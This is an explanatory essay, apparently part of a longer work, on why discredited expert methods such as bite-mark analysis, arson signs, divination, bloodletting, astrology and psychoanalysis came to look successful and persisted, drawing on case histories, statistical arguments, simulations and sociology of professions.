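In July 2026 Oregon released Robert Lyons, whom police had arrested for murder in 1989 based on bite-mark analysis (Wilson, 2026, *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science*). On 21 September a federal judge in Alabama overturned Charles McCrory's 1985 conviction for killing his wife. The judge called bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable" and gave the state six months to retry McCrory or free him. A month later McCrory was still in prison, and the state was asking the judge to reconsider (Segura and Smith, 2026, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*).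 Richard Souviron, the dentist who testified against McCrory and wrote the 2017 defence with Haller, has since withdrawn his testimony in the case.

### The Lime Street fire

Fire investigators also gave courts confident opinions based on signs that nobody had properly tested. They took certain burn patterns on a floor, or a fire that seemed unusually hot, as proof that somebody had poured petrol or another flammable liquid. *Fire Pattern Analysis and Case Study Review in Post-Flashover Fires* (2012) describes this as widely accepted practice until the early 1990s.

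On 15 October 1990 a house on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, burned down, killing two women and four children. Gerald Lewis, the husband of one of the women, escaped with his three-year-old son. He said the fire had begun on a couch, but investigators saw signs of arson and he faced a murder trial. Prosecutors hired the fire investigators John Lentini and John DeHaan.

The case depended partly on timing. In a burning room, hot gas collects under the ceiling until everything in the room ignites almost at once, which is called flashover. According to WNIJ (2011), an Illinois public radio station, Lentini calculated that an accidental fire would have needed about 20 minutes to reach flashover. Lewis's story seemed to describe a much faster fire.

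Lentini then noticed an identical house two doors away that was due for demolition. The investigators furnished it like the Lewis home and set fire to the couch without using any flammable liquid. The room reached flashover in under five minutes. Because the floor also burns after flashover, the fire left burn patterns on the kitchen floor like those investigators had taken as proof of a poured liquid. Prosecutors dropped the charges. *Fire* (DeHaan, 1992) described the reconstruction in the investigators' trade journal.

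The Lime Street team had several advantages over forensic dentists. They needed only the owner's consent to burn a condemned house, and they knew how the fire had started because they had lit it. They had also predicted a specific time, so they could not easily explain away a result four times faster. Because they were working for the prosecution, colleagues could not easily dismiss them as hostile outsiders. In a similar experiment in 1975, forensic dentists failed to match day-old bites to the people who had made them, whose identities the researchers knew, but courts still admitted forensic dentists' testimony.

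In its 1992 guide NFPA 921, the National Fire Protection Association told investigators to test their hypotheses and rejected many of the old signs of arson. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) later built a laboratory where researchers can burn full-sized rooms and measure the results.

The old beliefs still took years to fade. Texas executed Cameron Todd Willingham in 2004 for a house fire that killed his three daughters. At his trial, investigators had relied on the kind of burn patterns that Lime Street called into question. In 2005 ATF investigators burned two mock bedrooms and asked 53 of their colleagues which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Three answered correctly for the first room and three for the second. Guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers for each room.

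## How useless methods come to look successful

Most of the fire investigators who misread the two burned bedrooms were sincere and experienced, and so were most of the doctors, astrologers, analysts and dentists who trusted their own methods. Simple arithmetic shows why even people with a lot of honest experience often fail to notice that a method is useless or harmful.

Suppose 70% of people with a certain fever recover without treatment, and a popular treatment lowers this to 60%. A doctor who treats 100 patients sees about 60 recover. About ten more would have recovered if he had done nothing, but he can't tell which ten, and he has no untreated patients to compare them with.

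People who recover also tend to talk about their treatment more than people who don't, and those who die can't talk about it at all. If half of the 40 failures go unreported, the neighbours hear of 60 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 75%. The harmful treatment now seems better than no treatment, even to someone who knows that 70% recover on their own. In general, if a method succeeds in a share *s* of cases and a share *u* of the failures goes unreported, the apparent success rate is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)). In this example, the treatment looks as good as doing nothing when about 36% of the failures go unreported.

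A careful doctor could write down every case and leave some patients untreated, but he would need a lot of patients. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of patients needed in each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350.

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen risks, the middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference between the recovery rates. If the treatment lowered recovery only to 65%, each group would need almost 1,400 patients. With 20 patients in each group, those given the harmful treatment would recover at least as often as those left untreated in about three trials out of ten. A trial with groups the size of Pierre Louis's, 41 and 36 patients, would detect a ten-point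 difference only about 15% of the time. The two groups must also be alike, and Louis's were not.

Experience is a better guide to whether a treatment works when the effect is large and few people recover without it. James Lind needed to give oranges and lemons to only two sailors to see the benefit, because scurvy seldom clears up on a ship's diet. But most of the complaints that people took to bloodletters and psychoanalysts come and go on their own, so patients could improve even if the treatment did nothing.

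### Failures that nobody hears about

Divination, the attempt to learn hidden facts from omens or rituals, exists in most and perhaps all societies. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, built a simulation to find out how people could come to overrate it. Each simulated person keeps a tally of evidence for the method, α, and against it, β. The person's average estimate of how often the method works is α / (α + β). People add to the tally from their own experience, from what others tell them, and from seeing others use the method. They use it when the expected benefit is greater than the cost.

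Hong and Henrich modeled a method with a true success rate of 10%, which they treat as what chance would produce. Each generation learned from the one before until beliefs settled. When people started with almost no opinion, their average estimate settled at 11%. When they started with a stronger hunch that the method worked (an initial α of 10 or 20 instead of 1), it settled at 22% or 34%. The overestimate persists because every newcomer starts with the same hunch, and one lifetime's evidence is not enough to outweigh it. The hunch may come from human psychology, as Miton and colleagues argued about bloodletting, or from a worldview learned in childhood.

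Estimates also rose when people did not report 30% of their failures, and rose further when they did not report 60%. By the formula above, a method that works 10% of the time would appear from other people's stories to work 14% and 22% of the time respectively. Watching other people had a smaller and less regular effect. A sceptic with a sick child may pay a diviner because the possible benefit is so large, and an onlooker may take the payment as a sign of belief. The average estimate was 9% when the benefit was five times the cost, and about 14% when it was ten or twenty times the cost.

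None of these changes made the simulated people think the method worked most of the time. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults in southwest China how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the Yi mostly consult diviners about illness, and far more than 10% of illnesses get better by themselves. The simulated people also never consider what would have happened without the diviner. If they correctly put the success rate at 10%, they will still pay when the benefit is more than ten times the cost, even though doing nothing would work just as often.

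People seem to judge experts without comparing their success rate to chance. For his thesis, *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies* (2022), Hong asked Yi villagers about a diviner who correctly predicts the sex of 50 unborn babies out of 100. More than a quarter rated his ability as high or very high, and over half called it fair. Fewer than 15% thought that somebody guessing at random would get 50 right, and most expected a much lower score. A diviner who gets half right would seem gifted to someone who thinks guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Lack of schooling in statistics may not be the whole explanation. According to the University of Macau, experiments that Hong and Henrich published in 2026 found that people often fail to use the chance rate as a baseline for judging experts even when they know it.

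Predictions of a baby's sex are a good test of reporting because guesses should be right about 50% of the time. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, describes a study of such predictions in Chinese texts, from inscriptions on oracle bones to dynastic histories and local gazetteers. The texts report success about 90% of the time. If every recorded case really happened and the diviners were guessing, about eight out of nine failures must be missing. Some of the successes may instead be stories that people made up or improved after the birth, which would also make the diviners look more accurate than they were.

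### How far an excuse can protect a method

Following the psychologist Samuel Gershman, Hong points out in the same book that a reasonable person can blame a failure mostly on the practitioner, but should still lose a little confidence in the method each time. A long enough run of failures should therefore wear down even a strong belief.

A client might be 90% sure that a method of predicting a baby's sex is sound, but think that only half of all diviners can use it properly. She believes that a skilled diviner with a sound method would be right 90% of the time, and that anyone else would be right half the time. After one wrong prediction, her confidence in that diviner should drop from 50% to 22%, but her confidence in the method should drop only from 90% to 84%. So even correct reasoning leads her to blame the diviner more than the method.

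If the method is worthless, about half of all predictions will fail. If she hears of every case, each with a different diviner, then after about 26 predictions she should think the method more likely worthless than sound. But if half of the failures never reach her, she hears of two successes for every failure, and by the same calculation her confidence in the method should slowly rise. So a protective explanation alone only delays her discovery that the method is worthless, but it can prevent that discovery permanently if some failures also never reach her.

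Checking with a second expert doesn't necessarily help either. A Yi diviner reads bubbles in a bowl of egg yolk and water and names an animal to sacrifice. A doubtful client can then ask another diviner to confirm the choice from cracks in a burnt sheep bone. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client starts again until they are favourable. The check takes effort, but every sacrifice made this way will have passed it.

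### Praying for rain

Chinese officials tried for many centuries to end droughts by ritual. Hong's thesis argues that they really were trying to make rain and cared about results. According to the history of the Sui dynasty (581–618), officials should first correct injustices and reduce taxes, then bathe, fast and pray for the state. If no rain came within seven days, they should pray again, and if it still didn't come, they should turn to local gods known for bringing clouds. A popular handbook began with a rain dance. If that failed, people should close the town's southern gate and put water outside it, then expose shamans to the sun, and finally burn a pile of firewood on the sacred mountain.

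When people try one rainmaking method after another until it rains, the last one almost certainly appears to work. In 1078 Zeng Gong, the governor of Fuzhou, tried five methods in 20 days. If rain falls at random on one day in ten in a dry season, the chance of some rain within 20 days is 88%, and whichever method was in use when it came would get the credit.

Some rulers set a stricter test. Emperor Daizong of the Tang dynasty told the Buddhist monk Amoghavajra that he would get credit only for rain that fell within three days. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't account for the chance of rain in three days without a monk, which is 27% on the same assumption.

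People also compared shrines and rituals and took their prayers to the ones that seemed to work. If you test enough useless things, a few will do well by luck, a problem statisticians call multiple testing. Suppose people pray at 50 shrines on five occasions each, and each prayer has a 27% chance of being followed by rain within three days. There is about a two-in-three chance that, at one or more of the shrines, rain will follow at least four of the five prayers. Worshippers there could report every prayer truthfully and still have an impressive record. Real worshippers probably didn't report every prayer. Hong argues that failures are under-reported in the historical record, and he describes collections of successful rainmaking stories that circulated as proof of a practitioner's power. At times the state also spread methods that seemed to have worked.

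In the third century BC, the philosopher Xunzi wrote that rain after a sacrifice means nothing, because it is the same as rain without one. He still thought educated people should keep the rituals for their social value. His view remained a minority one, even among the elite, and officials kept praying for rain into the Qing dynasty, which ended in 1912.

### Credit for the last treatment

Sick people also try treatments one after another. Hong (2023), in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies*, shows how a bad treatment can then gain credit from the use of a good one, even if nobody hides a failure. His model assumes an illness that always clears up eventually and two treatments, the first of which works faster. People choose one treatment and switch to the other if they aren't better after a certain number of days, which Hong calls their patience. They credit whichever treatment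 they took last.

Let *p* be the share of people who try the better treatment first. Let φ₁ be the share of its users who recover before their patience runs out, and φ₂ the same share for the worse treatment. Two groups will credit the better treatment:

- those who tried it first and recovered in time, who make up *p*φ₁ of the population
- those who tried the worse one first, gave up on it and switched, who make up (1 − *p*)(1 − φ₂).

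The next generation starts with whatever its elders credit, in the same proportions. The shares stop changing when the proportion who try the better treatment first equals the proportion who credit it:

*p* = *p*φ₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − φ₂).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(2 − φ₁ − φ₂) = 1 − φ₂, so the stable share is

*p\** = (1 − φ₂) / (2 − φ₁ − φ₂).

Hong illustrates the model with two treatments that take 5 and 10 days on average. Recovery times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 days, and people wait 8 days. About 93% of people recover in time on the better treatment and 16% on the worse one. The formula gives a *p\** of about 0.93, so about 7% of people keep trying the worse treatment first indefinitely.

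If people wait only 5 days before switching treatments, half of those who take the better one are still ill when they switch, compared with over 99% of those who take the worse one. The share who start with the better treatment, *p\**, is then about 0.67. Out of every 100 people, about 33 switch from the better treatment and credit the worse one, and nearly all of the 33 who start with the worse treatment switch and credit the better one. Opinion therefore stays divided two to one, although one treatment works twice as fast. If people wait only 2 days, the split is almost even, because hardly anyone recovers on their first choice.

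A good treatment's reputation suffers in this model because people try it first and blame it for every slow recovery. Hong saw something similar in his fieldwork. Many villagers went to a traditional healer after a hospital had failed to help them quickly, then praised the healer and mentioned the hospital only when Hong asked.

The model assumes that patients credit the most recent treatment, but real patients may credit the one they already trust. It also assumes that everybody recovers, so it doesn't fit deadly diseases well. It is more realistic for complaints such as back pain or low mood, where people often move from one practitioner to the next. Hong also found that the worse treatment can disappear when people are patient enough. In a version where not everyone had heard of both treatments, a treatment that took 6 days on average died out when competing with one that took 5, provided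 that people waited 7 days, recovery times varied little and each person learned from only three others.

### A slow recovery as an advertisement

A treatment can even spread because it fails. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled home remedies that people copy from one another. In the model, sick people show the remedy they are using to everyone who visits. If it works, they soon recover and stop showing it, but otherwise they stay ill and keep showing it unless they give up on it.

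In their calculations, a sick user persuades one person a month to adopt the remedy, and an untreated illness lasts two months on average. The table uses both figures, leaves out deaths, and adds illustrative values for recovery time with a good remedy and for how soon people would give up on a remedy if they stayed ill.

| Remedy | Average time to recover | Average time before giving up | People won over by each user |
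|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1 month | 10 months | 0.9 |
| Useless, with persistent users | 2 months | 4 months | 1.3 |
| Useless, with impatient users | 2 months | 1 month | 0.7 |

A remedy spreads only if each user wins over more than one other person. Here the useless remedy with persistent users spreads while the effective one dies out, even though people abandon the useless one much more quickly. Tanaka and colleagues found that even a remedy that slows recovery can spread more than an effective one. This is more likely where custom or the effort of learning a remedy discourages people from dropping it.

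The effective remedy does better when people keep recommending it after they recover, or when the illness keeps coming back and satisfied users use it again where others can see. It would also do better if onlookers chose remedies by their results. Tanaka and colleagues assume that they don't, since an onlooker can seldom tell whether the other person has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. Their result depends on this assumption, which is reasonable because it is hard to tell a 60% recovery rate from a 70% one.

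The model applies poorly to treatments that doctors prescribe, such as bleeding in a hospital. It may apply better to treatments that patients recommend to friends. Someone who spends five years in analysis has far longer to talk about it than someone who felt better after three months of another therapy.

### Signs that aren't there

In the 1960s the American psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman found that trained observers can see a pattern in cases that don't contain it. They studied a test in which a patient draws a person and a clinician looks for signs of the patient's problems in the drawing. Clinicians reported, for instance, that suspicious patients tended to draw unusual eyes, and that men who worried about their masculinity drew broad shoulders. Controlled studies had found little or no support for such links.

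The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who had never heard of the test. Each drawing came with statements about the symptoms of the person who had supposedly drawn it, but the Chapmans had paired the drawings and symptoms so that they were unrelated. The students reported the same links that the clinicians had. Many still saw them when the Chapmans reversed the pairing, so that suspicious patients had drawn unusual eyes less often than the others. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation and traced it to ordinary associations between words and ideas, such as eyes with watchfulness.

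In a later study, the Chapmans turned to the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians of the time used it to identify homosexual men, whom psychiatry then classed as ill. Research had supported two signs with no obvious connection to sex, but clinicians mostly relied on others that sounded right and had no research support. Students again reported the plausible but invalid signs, even when the Chapmans had arranged the material so that a valid sign did go with homosexuality.

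Suppose a psychologist believes that suspicious patients draw odd eyes. She sees 100 patients, 40 suspicious and 60 trusting, and half of each group draw odd eyes. The 20 suspicious patients who draw odd eyes will seem to her like vivid confirmation. To notice that the sign is worthless, she would have to compare them with the 20 suspicious patients who draw ordinary eyes and the 30 trusting patients who draw odd ones, who are much easier to forget.

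The students' results also make agreement among clinicians weaker evidence. Clinicians in different cities could adopt the same wrong sign without training together or reading the same books, because they share their culture's associations. Their opinions would look independent, but by Goldman's reasoning their agreement would add no evidence. An astrologer who sees boldness in a chart where Mars is prominent probably learned the rule from a book, but she may then "confirm" it in her clients in the same way.

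### Good records, read too early

A published track record would remove several of these errors because it includes the failures and shows what each expert predicted. Huang shows in *Track Records* that a community can still go wrong if its members use such records too soon.

Huang simulates a group of scientists trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. The answer is one of six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their opinion, some more accurately than others. They also publish a forecast of the next toss, and everyone can see the average score of everyone else's forecasts. A forecast of a 30% chance of heads scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads, where 1 is perfect.

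In the baseline version, the scientists rank one another by these scores but form their opinions alone. In the other version, each also moves toward the average opinion of the colleagues with the best scores. Some listen only to the top 5% and others to as many as half of the group. They hear one another's conclusions but not the tosses behind them.

In 600 runs of each version, listening to the most successful forecasters made the group's opinions less accurate on average. It also weakened the link between how many colleagues relied on a scientist and how accurate that scientist was, so an outsider would have learned less by trusting the most respected members.

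After a handful of tosses, someone with a wrong opinion can easily have the best score by luck, and the others move towards that opinion. Once they agree, nobody can tell from their scores who is accurate. In Huang's example, two scientists put the chance of heads at 0.70 and 0.72, when the true figure is 0.70. By the standard used for the two groups of fever patients, it would take about 16,000 tosses to tell from their forecasts which one is right.

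Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists ignored one another until the 51st round and then followed colleagues with the best records, their opinions became much more accurate, because by then a good score usually meant a sound opinion. When half of them chose colleagues at random, the group improved only modestly, because random choices include bad colleagues. Waiting is the better remedy, but it is hard in fields where a single result takes years. It is also hard to expect individual scientists to choose at random, because they would usually do better by following the best record available.

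The result depends on how fast people learn whom to trust. In a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, the most reliable members end up studying the world directly and the rest learn to consult them. Agents in this model find out only how their own chosen advisers performed, and each success makes them slightly more likely to consult that adviser again, so they try different advisers for a long time before they form habits. Huang's scientists, by contrast, see the full ranking from the start and act on it at once.

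## What the four communities share and how they differ

The table compares the four communities on who controlled them, how they judged their work and what eventually weakened them.

| | Humoral medicine | Astrology | Psychoanalysis | Bite-mark comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who certified whom | Physicians examined physicians on Galen | Associations examine astrologers, but nobody needs their diploma | Training analysts analysed candidates, and institutes passed them | Board members examined dentists, and judges admitted their testimony |
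| What counted as success | A softer pulse, a calmer patient | A client who recognised himself | New insight, and improvement as the analyst saw it | Admitted testimony and a conviction |
| Who paid | Patients, families, towns and rulers | Clients and newspaper readers | Patients, candidates in training and some insurers | Mostly prosecutors |
| How members explained failure | The illness was too severe, or diseases had changed | The test was unfair, or its questions were poor | The patient was resisting | An individual examiner had erred |
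| Which tests existed | Louis's counts and hospital death rates | Hundreds of experiments, many of them blind | Members' surveys, then controlled trials, mostly of shorter therapy | Known-answer tests from 1975, then DNA |
| How members responded | They bled less and defended the past | They rejected the tests | Freud saw no need for tests; later analysts ran trials | They narrowed their claims and kept the method |
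| What weakened the community | A new picture of the body | Scholars left, but clients stayed | Drugs, rival therapies and payers | DNA exonerations and outside reviews |

Members set the standard of competence in all four communities, but the communities differ in most other ways. An explanation that suits one can therefore fail badly for another.

### Control of entry and legal monopoly

In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), the American sociologist Eliot Freidson argued that a profession differs from other occupations chiefly in controlling its own work, and that the state grants it this control. Doctors justified answering mainly to other doctors by claiming that outsiders don't know enough to judge medical work, that doctors are conscientious enough to need no supervision, and that the profession will discipline the few who aren't. All of this may be true, but if outsiders can't judge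 medical work, they have no way to check the other two claims.

Freidson also studied how doctors in a large group practice dealt with colleagues whose work they thought was poor. They spoke to the colleague privately, and if that failed, they stopped referring patients to him. Each doctor protected his own patients this way, but the doctors never pooled what they knew.

Andrew Abbott thought that sociologists had studied professions one at a time and missed the competition between them. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he calls a profession's accepted claim to a type of problem its jurisdiction. Professions defend their jurisdictions in law, in public opinion and at work, largely by offering an abstract account of the problem that rivals can't match. In one of his main examples, neurologists and then psychiatrists in the United States took over the problem of personal unhappiness from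 the clergy. On this view, a community can lose its jurisdiction to a rival whether or not its methods have failed a test.

Freidson's theory best fits the London College of Physicians, which could imprison a man for practising without its approval. Abbott's theory best fits psychoanalysis, whose institutes controlled a title but never had a legal monopoly on treating neurosis. Astrology fits both theories worst, because astrologers have no monopoly and have lasted longer than the physicians who practised bloodletting. The forensic dentists' board had no monopoly either, since a judge could let any dentist he considered qualified testify.

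Monopoly also didn't prevent improvement. Doctors today need a licence, as Galen's followers did, and they run thousands of controlled trials. In *Professionalism* (2001), Freidson himself defended professional control as protection against managers and markets driven mostly by cost and sales. Astrology partly supports his view, since an open market in horoscopes has never favoured accurate ones.

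### The poison oracle

The classic account of protective explanations is *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) by the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who did fieldwork among the Azande of what is now South Sudan between 1926 and 1930. He reported that Azande blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes, from a failed crop to a death, and asked oracles who was responsible. They most trusted an oracle called *benge*, which the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes as a strychnine-type poison made from the root of a creeper.

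An operator gave the poison to a chicken while a questioner asked the poison to kill the chicken if, say, a certain neighbour had bewitched his wife, and otherwise to spare it. They then gave poison to a second chicken and reversed the question, so that death meant the neighbour was innocent. The verdict stood only if one chicken died and the other lived.

This procedure is more careful than a physician's second opinion, but it can't distinguish a good oracle from a useless one. Suppose each chicken dies with probability *p*, whatever anyone asks. The chance of a confirmed "guilty" is *p*(1 − *p*), because the first chicken must die and the second must live. The chance of a confirmed "innocent" is the same, (1 − *p*)*p*. If half the chickens die, half of all consultations will give a confirmed verdict, split evenly between guilty and innocent. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann recommended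 the same procedure for getting fair results from a biased coin.

In the other consultations, both chickens died or both lived. Azande expected this sometimes and had explanations for it. Someone might have gathered the wrong plant or kept the poison too long, the operator might have broken a taboo on sex or certain foods, or a witch might have interfered. Azande also tested new batches of poison and threw away any that killed every chicken. Anyone who already believed in the oracle would find these explanations reasonable, and when Azande blamed a failure on a witch, they took it as further evidence of witchcraft.

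Evans-Pritchard also noticed that Azande mostly asked questions that experience could not easily settle. A man who heard that a journey would be dangerous stayed at home and never found out whether it would have been. While Evans-Pritchard lived there, he consulted the oracle about his own household and found it as satisfactory a way to run his affairs as any other he knew. He wrote that Azande "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but had no other idiom in which to reason against those beliefs. Robin Horton quotes this in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* and sees awareness of alternatives as the main thing that lets people question such a system.

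Evans-Pritchard listed twenty-two reasons why Azande did not see that their magic was futile. For example, they used magic alongside practical measures that did work, and a sceptic could doubt one practitioner without doubting them all. In *The Stability Of Beliefs* (1952), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued that the system was strong because its beliefs support one another. A believer can defend each belief by appealing to the others, has spare explanations for any new difficulty, and deals with objections one at a time, so the objections never accumulate. Polanyi thought scientists protect their theories in much the same way.

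People can also invent such explanations without any tradition behind them. Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* describes an experiment that the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran on university students. Each student asked an adviser yes-or-no questions over an intercom, not knowing that the answers had been chosen at random beforehand. One student asked whether he should keep dating a girl his family disapproved of, and was told "no". He explained the answer himself by suggesting that an outsider might see things he was blind to.

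When answers contradicted each other, students assumed that the adviser had learned more or changed his mind, or that they had asked the question badly. Some wondered whether the answers were random, but they didn't check, and they dropped the idea if the answers made sense. Zeitlyn found a similar response among Mambila diviners in Cameroon, who read answers from leaves moved by a spider. They took a contradiction as a reason to explore new possibilities.

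Protective explanations fit psychoanalysis best of the four communities, because the theory itself explains why people object to it. They fit bite-mark comparison worst, because once DNA had identified another man, dentists could blame a colleague but could no longer explain the result away.

Some scholars think Evans-Pritchard made the system look too tidy. Geschiere's *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later* contrasts Evans-Pritchard's orderly picture with the uncertainty and disorder in recent studies of witchcraft. The philosopher Peter Winch objected that it was a mistake to judge the oracle as a scientific hypothesis, because Azande were not using it as one. Philosophers who treat psychoanalysis as interpretation defend it in a similar way. A reply to Winch's article, also titled *Understanding a Primitive Society*, notes that some people see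 the same argument about religion as a way to evade criticism.

Protective explanations also didn't preserve the beliefs forever. *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)* (Braak, 2024) reports that the kind of witchcraft Evans-Pritchard described has disappeared among South Sudanese Azande, though other kinds remain.

### Organisations that avoid inspecting their own work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations survive because they look the way society expects, whatever their results. A school needs certified teachers and a recognised curriculum, and a hospital needs licensed doctors and accepted procedures. Close inspection would show how far the actual work differs from the official picture, so managers leave the work to professionals, avoid data on results and keep the goals vague, as when hospitals aim to "treat,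 not cure, patients."

Meyer and Rowan call this separation of official structure from daily work "decoupling". It depends on a "logic of confidence", in which people assume that others are competent and acting in good faith. Accrediting bodies and governments make the same assumption when they take credentials at face value. An inspection breaks the assumption and can feel like an accusation, so people tend to inspect organisations they don't control. Meyer and Rowan observed that the American federal government evaluated social programmes run by states and local authorities, but usually not those entirely under its own control.

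Rivals and critics ran or demanded many of the tests in the four cases. Van Helmont challenged the physicians to a test, and Eysenck, a psychologist outside psychoanalysis, compiled recovery rates for its patients. But Pierre Louis and Adam Freeman tested the methods of their own professions.

The theory best fits the psychoanalytic institutes and the forensic dentists' board. Both could count graduates or diplomates every year without learning whether their judgments were right. The theory fits astrology worst, since astrologers ran about half of the studies of their own claims. It also fits nineteenth-century hospitals poorly, because several published their death rates for pneumonia.

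Meyer and Rowan offered examples and proposed ways to test the theory, but did not measure how common decoupling is. They did not regard it as fraud. They thought that trusting people may be the most reasonable way to get the best work from them when the official rules do not suit the job.

### Customers who need a verdict

Anthropologists have often explained divination as a way to make decisions that people will accept. Azande could appeal against an oracle's verdict to a higher authority, and finally to the king, whose oracle could end the dispute. According to Zeitlyn's *Spiders In and Out of Court*, the king's oracle used the same poison and technique as the others, so it was no more likely to be right.

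A criminal court also has to reach a decision with the evidence it has. A prosecutor with a suspect and a possible bite mark gains a lot from a dentist who declares a match and very little from one who says the mark is too unclear. If each dentist has a 20% chance of declaring a match from a poor photograph, and the prosecutor can ask up to five, there is a 67% chance that at least one will declare a match, and the jury may hear only from that dentist. When careful experts refuse to testify about unclear marks, as Gerald Vale had done before the Marx case, they leave the work to less careful ones.

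This mechanism fits bite marks best. It partly fits bloodletting, since a family with a dying child wanted the doctor to do something. It fits psychoanalysis worst, because a patient doesn't need a ruling by a certain date and can leave at any time.

### Loyalty to teachers and the profession's standing

Loyalty to teachers best explains the Edinburgh dispute over bleeding, in which Alison defended his teachers' practice and the younger Bennett attacked it. Candidates in the psychoanalytic institutes also depended on their teachers for a career. Loyalty explains less about astrology, because astrologers can buy a textbook and start work.

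Concern for a profession's standing can also encourage correction. The forensic dentists' board suspended Michael West to protect its reputation, and West and Souviron both later rejected evidence they had once given. They did so decades after the trials, when they had less to lose.

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on American life scientists. It identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. An algorithm that compares the wording and keywords of papers, not their citations, marked out 3,076 small subfields in which these researchers had worked. The study compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent researchers had not died.

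| After the star's death | Change relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| Papers by the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Papers by everyone else | +8.6% |
| Papers by everyone else that became the most cited 1% of their year | about +38% |

The growth came largely from people new to the subfield, who worked on its central questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had blocked anyone directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal health grants, and three others edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous person. Collaborators may have mattered more after the death. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders published about 14% more after the death if none of the star's collaborators sat on the grant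 panels, and no more than before if some did. The estimate for stars with collaborators on the panels is imprecise, and Azoulay and colleagues treat such comparisons as correlations.

This is good evidence that gatekeepers affect who works on a problem, even in a field with laboratories and experiments, but weaker evidence that they protect errors. The newcomers mostly did not overturn the field's beliefs, and they wrote fewer papers elsewhere, so their total output did not rise. Earlier studies also found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept a major new theory. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a young field by giving it shared methods.

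### Closeness, certainty and replication

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, examined 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. They checked the claims against a large set of experiments run by robots. The data were noisy, but no author or journal had decided which results to publish.

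Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time when they shared an author and 88.9% of the time when they came from separate teams. But among the 2,493 claims that could be compared in detail, those studied by independent teams were more likely to match the robots' results. A claim that many papers supported had about a 45% higher predicted chance of replicating if a dispersed community had studied it than if a few central authors had. In a highly centralised community, a claim with many supporting papers had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim with one.

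These are correlations, and some effects may be both easier to reproduce and more attractive to new teams. Still, the correlations help quantify Goldman's point about experts who echo one another. The second dentist in the Stinson case, who praised the first one's methods, resembles an overlapping author.

Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists cannot simply avoid the problem by keeping apart. To trust a finding, a researcher has to understand the methods or know the reputation of the people behind it. Both usually come from shared training, data and colleagues, which make the researcher's agreement less informative. So as scientists become more closely connected, they grow more confident in their findings, but those findings become less likely to hold up elsewhere. Duede and Evans suggest that funders support separate teams with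 different methods, much as competition authorities prevent monopolies.

The argument is plausible, but its main evidence here is the drug study, and Evans worked on both, so by the argument's own standard they are not independent confirmations. Duede and Evans also say that innovation follows a star scientist's death only when former students don't control the journals and grant panels, which goes beyond what Azoulay and colleagues found.

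Closeness best explains the certainty of psychoanalysts, since each had spent years in a room with a senior colleague. It is the worst explanation for the certainty of astrologers, because the experts among them were very confident even though astrologers agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance.

### Four endings

Doctors gave up bleeding within about a generation, when they came to think that treatment should defend the body instead of draining it. They still had patients and other treatments to offer them, so the profession kept its income and its licence. This probably made the change easier.

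American psychoanalysts lost patients and hospital posts to rivals, as Abbott's theory would predict. In 1979 Rafael Osheroff, a kidney doctor with severe depression, spent seven months at Chestnut Lodge, a Maryland hospital, where he received intensive psychotherapy and no antidepressants. He got worse. His family moved him to another hospital, which gave him drugs, and he went home within about three months. He sued Chestnut Lodge, and the parties settled in 1987 without a court ruling on psychoanalytic theory. Psychiatrists argued for years about whether patients had a right to treatments that had passed trials.

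Payers also grew impatient with long treatment. In 1975 the insurer Aetna cut federal employees' coverage from almost unlimited psychotherapy to 20 outpatient visits a year. A patient in analysis four times a week would use those up in five weeks.

DNA tests and government reviews have led to overturned convictions and tighter limits on what forensic dentists may claim, but American courts can still admit their evidence. Astrology lost status three centuries ago but is still practiced.

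Test results alone seldom changed a practice. Louis concluded from his figures that bleeding should be used in fewer cases. Forensic dentists failed a known-answer test in the year of the Marx decision, but a Texas commission did not advise judges to stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until four decades later. Astrology has failed experimental tests for decades, with no visible drop in belief.

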